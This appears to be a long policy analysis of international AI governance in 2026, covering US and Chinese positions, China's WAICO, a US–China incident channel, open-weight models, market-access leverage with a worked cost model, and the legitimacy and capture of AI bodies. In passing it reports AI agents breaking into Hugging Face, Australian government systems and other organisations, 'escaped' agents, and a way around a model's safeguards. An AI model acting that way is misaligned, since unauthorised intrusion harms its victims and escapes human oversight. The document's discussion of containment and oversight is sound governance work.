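Britain, Australia and the European Union could probably agree on strict requirements for auditors fairly quickly, because all three favour closer supervision of frontier developers. But few of the leading developers have their headquarters there. A group that included the United States and China would cover almost all of those developers but would probably agree on much less. In late 2026 the United States rejected international regulation of AI, and China was setting up its own organisation. Any coalition of other countries therefore had to find a way to influence companies whose governments would not join it.

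### What wide groups have agreed

The G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, has discussed AI since 2016. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes an analysis of 71 official G20 documents up to 2024 that found no language of competition or rivalry in passages on governing AI. Turobov takes this as a sign that the members kept AI separate from their other disputes. But the documents also required little of anyone. The AI principles that the G20 adopted in 2019, for example, were non-binding, so governments had little reason to oppose them.

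A major power can decline to join even an undemanding declaration. The United States stayed away from the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 and did not join its declaration, which covered AI among other subjects. This was partly because of American concerns about the host, South Africa, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

The absence of the United States or China matters because the two countries have most of the hardware. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. A coalition that included neither country could regulate every large training run on its own territory and still miss most frontier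 models. Its influence over the companies that develop those models would come mainly from their customers in its member countries.

### Why the United States resists binding rules

Respekt's *Británie má v plánu navrhnout globální pravidla pro regulaci AI* reports that the Trump administration, which calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, sees global regulation as a loss of sovereignty and an obstacle to American industry. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

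Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, also makes a security argument. In remarks quoted by Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he says that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American developers to stay ahead. The first claim is wrong as a general statement, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The second is more plausible, because defenders benefit from having the best models, but that is no reason to leave those models badly contained.

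After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He did not explain what moderate regulation would require.

The United States also relies on voluntary measures at home. Under an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, officials use a classified process to decide which frontier models are covered, and developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly rules out compulsory licences or approval. American negotiators would therefore find it hard to promise other countries that American developers will accept a duty they do not have at home.

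The United States does cooperate internationally on supply and growth. Pax Silica, its partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by the end of June. At the partnership's June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Several governments that want stricter rules for developers, including the Netherlands and Germany, have also joined Pax Silica and would have to consider that relationship before confronting an American company.

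### Why China is building its own organisation

China's prime minister, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and help make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

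Xi presented WAICO as a response to the global South's call for a role in developing and governing AI, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That framing is likely to appeal to governments that worry more about access than loss of control. In consultations before a UN meeting in July, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

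WAICO's published aims do not include testing frontier models or inspecting developers. It could eventually do either, but for now it is closer to a development organisation than to the standards body that the Finnish and Norwegian leaders want. WAICO also need not divide the world into blocs. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement only three weeks after joining Pax Silica.

China has its own reasons for distrusting American safety proposals. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American initiative to limit a capability as a trap (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). American export controls on chips make that suspicion easy to understand. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expect more controls and argue that these will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

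### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. American participants later said that the Chinese delegation had treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical problem and turned the conversation to export controls. That November, the two governments nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

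The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026. Then Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both the US and Chinese governments. In September the two countries held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI under their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for defusing serious AI incidents.

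The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). In a November speech, Bessent said the United States and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

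Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent announced afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA notes that no written statement included this. Apparently, neither government had announced by early December that the incident channel was working.

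In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said that for such a channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other, and probably employ technical staff to handle the messages.

The choice of threshold would greatly affect which incidents prompted a warning. Triolo suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country could trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, if it crossed from one country to the other, would meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

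A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff who exchange routine reports might be more likely to keep talking during a crisis than ministers who speak only when something has gone wrong.

The arrangement requires little of either government, and neither has to trust the other's motives, so it is one of the few measures both might keep. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Other countries would gain little directly. For example, a channel between the American and Chinese governments would not have alerted Australia when an OpenAI agent got into its government's systems.

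### Open-weight models

A coalition will find it hardest to reach developers that publish their models and have no office in any member country. In January 2025, for example, Italy's data protection authority questioned the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, but Italians could still download the models and run them on their own computers.

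A coalition can bar such a developer from selling a product, but it can't withdraw the copies people already have. Rules for the developer would therefore protect people only from its future models, and only if the developer had some reason to obey.

How much this matters depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI used an index combining many benchmarks to estimate that the average gap was about three months. A month earlier, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's best model trailed the leading American ones, most of all in software engineering and cyberattack tasks. A general index may therefore understate the gap in some of the abilities that matter most for security. Both measurements are more than a year old, so the gap may have changed. In October 2026, McGuire still thought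 China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up.

If the gap is about three months, testing the leading closed models gives governments roughly that much warning before anyone can download a similar model. Software companies could use the time to fix weaknesses that the closed models had found. A legislature could do very little in three months, so it would need to have passed the necessary laws already.

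A coalition could also require businesses that use open-weight models, such as hospitals and banks, to choose models that have passed an independent test, whoever made them. This would protect patients and customers from careless use, but criminals would ignore it. Websites that host models could delay publishing a dangerous one, though its developer could distribute it in other ways.

A complete ban on open-weight models would harm the coalition itself, because these models reduce dependence on American companies, a dependence that June's export controls on Anthropic's models exposed. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) suggests that Britain should invest in open-source projects with European and Commonwealth partners. A coalition might therefore want to restrict the most dangerous open-weight models while funding others.

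### Safety as a condition of market access

Most frontier developers want foreign customers. Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, dpa-AFX reported. Two specialists, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, had proposed a stricter condition in October. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their argument that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa should combine their markets with the European Union's. Developers would have to accept compulsory testing before release and independent audits to sell there.

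Macron's condition would be easier to meet than the one LaForge and Orr propose, because the Paris Call sets no deadlines and lets developers decide much of what they must do. It might lead Google and Meta to sign without changing how they test their models. LaForge and Orr's condition would require more of developers, giving them a stronger reason to refuse it.

Companies have responded to such pressure both by changing their products and by withholding them. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. In 2024 Meta released new open-weight models that could interpret images but withheld them from the European Union, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. OpenAI could regain paying customers by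 making fairly cheap changes, whereas Meta had less direct income to lose because it was giving its models away.

### A worked example

The same reasoning can be written as a rule. A developer that wants the highest profit will comply if:

profit lost by leaving the coalition's markets > cost of testing + cost of delay

The figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose a developer has $40 billion in annual sales and keeps half of that after paying to run its models. Training costs are left out because the developer would train the models anyway. Tests and audits cost $0.5 billion a year. Holding each new model back for an extra month sends some customers to competitors, which costs another $2.5 billion a year in profit. Complying therefore costs $3 billion a year.

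If the coalition provides 10 per cent of the developer's revenue, leaving would cost 40 × 0.10 × 0.5 = $2 billion, and the developer leaves. At 30 per cent, leaving would cost $6 billion, and the developer complies. The break-even share is 15 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the developer delays its models everywhere. It could instead release them on time in the rest of the world and make only the coalition wait. The cost of delay would then fall to 10 or 30 per cent of $2.5 billion, and both coalitions would succeed:

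| Billions of dollars a year | Coalition with 10% of revenue | Coalition with 30% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in the coalition | 4 | 12 |
| Profit the developer loses by leaving | 2 | 6 |
| Cost of complying, with a worldwide delay | 3 | 3 |
| Cost of complying, with a delay only in the coalition | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Coalition's loss if the developer leaves and a similar model is available | 1 | 3 |
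| Coalition's loss if the developer leaves and no similar model is available | 6 | 18 |

The result depends on how long testing is assumed to delay a release. If it caused no delay, a coalition that accounted for only 2.5 per cent of the developer's revenue would be large enough. Governments that want compliance should therefore start testing while a model is still in development, and accept one another's results instead of repeating the tests. Letting the developer release the model elsewhere first would also make compliance cheaper, but people in other countries could then use the untested model to attack the coalition.

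Some rules cannot apply to only one market. A developer that tests its models in California has to contain them there, even if the rule comes from Brussels. Better containment would therefore cost the same whatever the size of the coalition, though developers would recover part of the cost by protecting their own systems.

The last two rows of the table show what the coalition would lose, assuming that customers who switch to a similar model lose the equivalent of a quarter of their spending, mainly from rewriting software and retraining staff. Customers who have no similar model to switch to are assumed to lose one and a half times their spending, because the old model was worth much more to them than it cost.

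These losses affect the developer's decision because it may expect the coalition to back down. Suppose it thinks the larger coalition will exclude it with probability *p*. Its expected loss from refusing is then *p* × $6 billion, and complying costs $3 billion, so it complies only if *p* is more than one half. Many developers would doubt that governments would accept an $18 billion loss, but a $3 billion loss would be much easier to accept.

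A coalition therefore does best when developers compete. Once one leading developer has complied, customers can switch to it if another leaves. Governments could begin with the companies that signed the Paris Call and use their participation to press the others. If all the leading developers refused together, the coalition's threat would probably fail, though a joint refusal might break competition law.

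The example leaves out retaliation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. Any such penalty would add to the coalition's loss. A group that includes the European Union and India could bear it more easily than Britain or Australia could alone, but would take longer to agree on a response.

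### Other kinds of pressure

Governments and businesses have other ways of influencing a developer that stays outside, but a coalition of middle powers controls only some of them.

| Pressure | Who controls it | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | The United States and a few countries in the supply chain | Developers that need imported chips | Developers with enough chips or a domestic supplier |
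| Cloud access | Mainly American companies, under US law | Developers that rent computing power | Developers with their own data centres |
| Procurement | Each government, for its own purchases | Developers that want public contracts | Developers that sell only to businesses and consumers |
| Insurance | Insurers, or legislatures that make cover compulsory | Companies that need cover to do business | Rich developers; companies outside the territory |
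| Liability | Legislatures and courts | Companies with assets that a court can seize | Developers with no assets there; unidentified users |

Chip controls are the strongest of these against Chinese developers. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened them again and applied them to chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But China is trying to build its own supply and has ordered few of the less advanced chips it can still buy under licence, so the controls may matter less the longer they last. The United States uses them mainly to keep its lead, so a Chinese developer could not expect to escape them by adopting better safety measures.

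Government procurement can discourage safety as well as encourage it. On 5 June, Trump signed a memorandum ordering American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, so a developer could lose a customer by refusing a dangerous use. Other governments can buy only from developers that accept audits, but they spend much less than the United States.

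Insurance and liability are more useful to a coalition because its members can create the legal duties themselves. A German court could order a developer with German assets to pay for damage caused by its AI agents, even if they were trained in the United States. If the developer had no assets in Europe, the victim would have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Members could also hold local businesses responsible for the models they choose. Those businesses would then have a reason to ask developers for proof of insurance or testing, including some developers the courts cannot reach.

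### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain hopes to combine a small coalition with a wide agreement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wants members to agree on "a single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*).

Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reports a speech in which he explained that small working groups agreed on principles and each country then applied them at home. The method suits governments that dislike a global regulator. But by late 2008 several large American and European banks had failed or needed rescue, and the crisis was spreading to the other members, whose regulators had legal power over their own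 banks. AI has not yet done comparable damage, and few governments have comparable authority over frontier developers.

At the end of November, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four aims, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
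- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public benefits from AI, and people with harmful intentions cannot get hold of it.

Leaders would adopt the compact at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Britain's AI Security Institute was to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 leaders met in Florida in December 2026.

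The Florida meeting had not taken place by 4 December, and British officials did not expect much from it. Politico's reporting, retold in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, suggested that AI would not get a separate session and that the war in Ukraine would dominate. Jonathan Black, who used to prepare G20 summits for British prime ministers, expected only something general, such as a speech by Burnham. Officials usually settle the outline of the next summit's agreement at meetings between December and March.

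Some people in the British government imagine two stages, in which countries would first agree on technical standards that the companies could largely supervise themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later and probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both. The first stage is realistic because developers are already working on many of the standards. However, Andrew Strait, who worked at the AI Security Institute until August, said fully developed standards would take years. Burnham told members of parliament that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards.

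Britain could ask willing members to adopt a short standard on containment and incident reports in the spring, before the G20 summit in Manchester in November. The United States and China could join later, or accept only the part on incident reports. The full G20 could still discuss the standard at the summit, and by then its members would know whether it had worked in practice.

The British government intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids passing a law that Britain might soon have to change, and it may reassure American companies. But if the Manchester Compact made safety a condition of market access, Britain would have no dedicated AI law with which to apply that condition.

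## The right to make rules for others

Barbados does not belong to the G20, so it will have no vote on Britain's Manchester Compact, even though an escaped AI agent could attack a Barbadian bank as easily as a British one. Most countries are in the same position. An institution is legitimate if people have good reason to respect its decisions even when they dislike them and nobody can force them to comply. Legitimacy matters a great deal for AI because few of the proposed bodies could enforce their decisions.

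### Three grounds of legitimacy

People may accept a rule because they, or someone who answers to them, had a say in it, as in the UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote whatever its size. They may also accept it because the procedure was open and fair, as when ICAO asks its members to comment on a draft aviation standard and lets any of them opt out publicly. Or they may accept it because the results are good. INPO, the American nuclear operators' association, gives the public no vote and keeps its grades secret, so its authority rests largely on how safely the reactors run. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called the first and last of these "input" and "output" legitimacy, and Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" for the quality of the procedure.

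A summit's right to make rules for others comes mainly from giving people a say through leaders who answer to them at home. It therefore has no authority over countries the host did not invite, which is why uninvited governments resented the Nuclear Security Summits. A standards body relies on its procedure, which includes published drafts, comment periods and voting rules. But a government that cannot afford to send an expert for three years gains little from an open committee.

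An industry association relies on results for its legitimacy, because nobody elected its members and they usually meet in private. This is awkward for a new organisation such as SAFA, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning. SAFA has no results yet, and one serious accident at a member company could discredit it.

Many countries outside the FATF follow its rules because they fear how banks will react to a bad rating, although they had no say in writing the rules and still complain. An AI body would not have banks to put that pressure on countries at first, so it would need more genuine consent than the FATF did.

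### The case for universal participation

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead on AI because it is the only body that represents the whole world, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News Service report from the Bridgetown summit. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

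In 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution creating a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss it. The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. They include two Americans and two Chinese, and all serve as individuals who do not represent their governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". The panel publishes an annual report and shorter briefs, but must leave out military uses.

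The United Nations says the panel gives its assessments to all UN members at the same time, so a country with no AI laboratories can read the same evidence as the US government. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. This probably makes the findings easier for rival governments to accept, but small countries have to work out for themselves how to respond.

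The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. It was open to all 193 UN members, as well as companies, researchers and campaigners. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined a discussion on AI. That is hard to believe literally, because the General Assembly had already passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, but an earlier count supports his general point that many countries had been absent from international discussions of AI. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by a UN advisory body, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none.

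Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, has shown what those countries might ask for. At Bridgetown an interviewer asked her whether a developer should compensate a Barbadian bank that its agent had broken into, and whether her government needed a "kill switch" to block the developer's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, according to the UN News Service. She added that a buyer's ability to end the service "has to be a condition of the sale".

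Such a switch would be useful if a model that Barbadian companies had bought malfunctioned, but it would not stop an agent attacking from abroad. Australia had not bought the OpenAI agent that got into its government's systems, so a condition of sale could not have helped. The switch also would not work on an open-weight model running on a local computer.

Buyers may worry just as much that someone else will switch a model off. When Anthropic disabled two models worldwide in June because of American export controls, its foreign customers had no say in the decision. The scientific panel notes that open-weight models have the advantage that their producer cannot withdraw them. A fair contract would therefore let the buyer's government stop the service and also require the seller to give notice before stopping it.

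Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a frontier developer could easily refuse its terms. It would be harder to refuse a hundred countries that all used the same model contract. The Global Dialogue would be a good place to draft that contract, because the countries that need it are already there and drafting it would not require the consent of the United States or China.

### The case against

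Universal bodies tend to be slow. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit they extended the talks only until 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung. Nabil reports in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that India, Russia and three other countries voted against a 2023 UN resolution that merely stressed the need to address the problems these weapons raise, and that eight more, including China and Israel, abstained.

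Nabil concludes that a single UN agency for AI would fail, because its members would disagree even more about a broad mandate than a narrow one. He would rather have existing UN agencies deal with AI in their own fields and offer voluntary guidance to countries that want it. The essay predates the incidents of 2026, which have made some of the risks easier to define. Its argument about mandates still applies, and is a reason to prefer a body that deals only with containment or incident reports over one that deals with AI in general.

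The UN also struggles to make rules that are both universal and binding. Every member can vote in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on matters like AI security are only recommendations. The Security Council can bind all members, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and almost all the leading AI developers are based in two of those five countries. Either of the two could block a rule without openly vetoing it, since other governments would be unlikely to propose one that was certain to fail.

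American opposition has already weakened the new bodies. The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China and Russia voted in favour. Two countries abstained, so about 70 of the UN's members did not vote, which suggests an equal right to take part does not produce equal participation. The United States sent only a working-level official to Geneva. The General Assembly has so far authorised just one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

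Another objection is that most UN members cannot test the systems they would be voting on. This is true but not decisive, since members of parliament vote on medicines laws without being able to test drugs. However, they can rely on an agency that does, and UN members have no equivalent for frontier models. The panel assesses published evidence, much of which comes from the developers.

The UN is therefore better suited to deciding what help and information countries are entitled to than to writing a containment standard. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, one participant compared the UN's most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's, coordinating existing bodies.

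### The gap in capacity

Before the Bridgetown summit, the UN's technology envoy said that high-income countries have 500 computer security response teams, while low-income countries have six. The figures come from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. The bank counts more than 80 high-income economies and about 25 low-income ones, which gives an average of roughly six teams per high-income economy and one for every four low-income economies.

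These teams find out how an intruder got in, help the victim recover and warn others. In July, neither of the organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed that Anthropic's models had broken in. If that happened in a country without a team, the victim would depend on the developer for the warning and would struggle to check whether its account was complete.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that the companies choose to share.

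But poorer countries also know things the leading testers do not. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text, and their safeguards may not suit local habits. The panel cites a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language, which an English-language test could easily miss. Including these countries would therefore improve the results as well as give more people a say.

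### Whether help can buy consent

Guterres has proposed a $3 billion global fund to build skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, according to remarks published by UN India. An equal split among the 118 countries that belonged to none of the seven initiatives would give each about $25 million. Berliner Zeitung reports that the Bridgetown hosts' final declaration named no donors.

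Other help is further along or would cost less. A UN-backed network now has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at Bridgetown also proposed that countries in a region share a pool of AI chips.

The best precedent for exchanging help for consent is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. China and India stayed out at first, partly because replacing the banned chemicals would be expensive. In 1990 the richer members agreed to create a fund to cover the extra cost. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got half the seats on the committee that runs the fund.

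The AI proposal links money to rules less closely than the ozone fund did. The fund paid countries to do what the treaty required, whereas most recipients of AI aid have no frontier developer to restrain. The rule-makers want these countries' support, such as refusing to buy from a developer that fails an audit. But the countries can also seek help elsewhere. China presents its new organisation, WAICO, as a partner for countries that want to build their own capacity, and Chinese companies already give away capable models.

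Help is more likely to win lasting support if it lets the recipients judge the rules for themselves. Cheap access to a model makes a country more dependent on its supplier, but a trained testing team could tell its government if the supplier's safety claims were wrong. Governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before the Geneva meeting, so training would give them something they have already asked for. But it would not settle who writes the rules. Mohamed Al Menfi, head of Libya's Presidential Council, asked in Geneva for both wider use of AI in Africa and a greater African role in designing the rules, according to GDN Online.

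### How a regulator comes to serve an industry

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Capture rarely requires bribery, since officials may hope for a job in the industry, depend on it for money or information, or spend so much time with its experts that they start to see problems as they do.

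The greatest danger for an AI body is depending on developers for information, because they know the most about their own models. The movement of staff between regulators and companies may matter less than people assume. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers who left the SEC, the American financial regulator, for private law firms had generally been tougher in their enforcement cases than those who stayed, perhaps to show how good they were. A ban on hiring from the industry would also leave an AI body with few people who understood frontier models.

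Neutral funding is also scarce. The Brookings Institution, which published the account by Tanner and colleagues, receives unrestricted donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, though it says the donations do not influence its findings. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues have questioned even the UN panel, arguing in Tech Policy Press that its preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence.

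### Which safeguards work

The panel found little evidence on whether existing rules for AI work in practice, so the best evidence on safeguards comes from other fields.

The strongest evidence for outside funding comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to commission pollution audits, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random to about half of 473 factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to state falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories then reduced their pollution.

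Under the White House Accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, which is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The Gujarat experiment made several changes at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but an AI body could copy all of them. The companies could still provide the money, as FINRA's members do, if they had no influence over who audited them.

**Published findings.** Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied a rule that made larger water suppliers in Massachusetts mail their customers an annual report on water quality. They estimated in 2008 that the rule had reduced serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent. Customers could understand the reports and complain, even though they could not easily change supplier. An AI body would need to publish something equally clear, such as whether a developer had passed its last containment test.

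**Independent board members** are popular, and the Hassabis plan for an American self-regulator includes them, but the evidence is discouraging. Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black found in 2002 that large American companies with more independent boards did not perform better financially, though profit is a poor measure of how well a board protects the public. Most directors of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, were formally independent. Outside directors learn most of what they know from the managers they supervise, so an AI body's independent members would need their own technical staff and the right to order a test.

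**Appeal.** An effective right of appeal can change decisions even at the UN. People on the Security Council's list of al-Qaeda suspects originally had no independent way to challenge the freezing of their assets. After European judges objected, the Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review the listings. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the Council's sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers it to the full Council. Most completed reviews have ended in removal.

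Appeals usually protect the person or company that the regulator has punished, but a captured regulator punishes too little. An AI body should therefore also let victims and foreign governments appeal when it approves a model or closes an investigation.

**Seats for civil society.** The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its members' votes equally between environmental, social and business groups. This gives campaigners power over its standards, but Allen Blackman and colleagues, who studied certified forests in Mexico, found no evidence that certification had reduced deforestation. Civil-society members can stop companies from controlling the agenda, but they can't tell whether an AI developer's test environment is sealed unless someone pays for experts to examine it.

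An AI body with limited political influence should first insist on assigning auditors itself and publishing their conclusions. Companies may find it easier to offer a few board seats, but that would change much less.

### Secret findings and public trust

A report on a dangerous weakness in a model can also serve as instructions for exploiting it. The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 in June was about a simple way around one of the model's safeguards. Describing the method in full while the model was still on sale would have helped attackers, but without the details, outsiders could not easily judge whether the American government's export controls were justified. Secrecy can also help a captured regulator, because outsiders cannot criticise lenient decisions they don't know about.

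The usual proposal is to give different readers different amounts of detail. Participants in the discussion described by Tanner and colleagues suggested separating what developers disclose to the public from what they show to institutions and evaluators. The Paris Call similarly promises to publish only the non-sensitive results of evaluations. Neither explains who decides what is sensitive. A workable version might have three levels:

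- The public would learn which model the testers examined, who they were, whether it passed and whether they had withheld anything.
- Regulators in every country where people use the model would also learn what harm the weakness could cause and how to guard against it.
- Only the developer and a few cleared evaluators would see the method of attack.

The middle level could be enough for a bank supervisor in Barbados. She would need to know that a safeguard had failed and whether the banks should stop using the model until the developer had fixed it, but not how to defeat the safeguard.

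The developer should not decide by itself what to withhold, because it might classify an embarrassing finding as a dangerous one. Britain deals with a similar problem through its Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament. They read classified material and publish reports with asterisks marking removed text, so readers know that something is missing. But the prime minister has the final say over what they must remove. An international body could give the final say to a small group of reviewers from several countries, including some without a frontier developer, and require them to give a general reason for each deletion.

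Secrecy should also have a time limit, like the 90-day deadline that software researchers often use. On the day the testers finish, the body could publish a digital fingerprint of the full report, a short code calculated from its text. When the body released the report, anyone could repeat the calculation to confirm that nobody had altered the text. An open-weight model would need a longer delay, because nobody can repair the downloaded copies.
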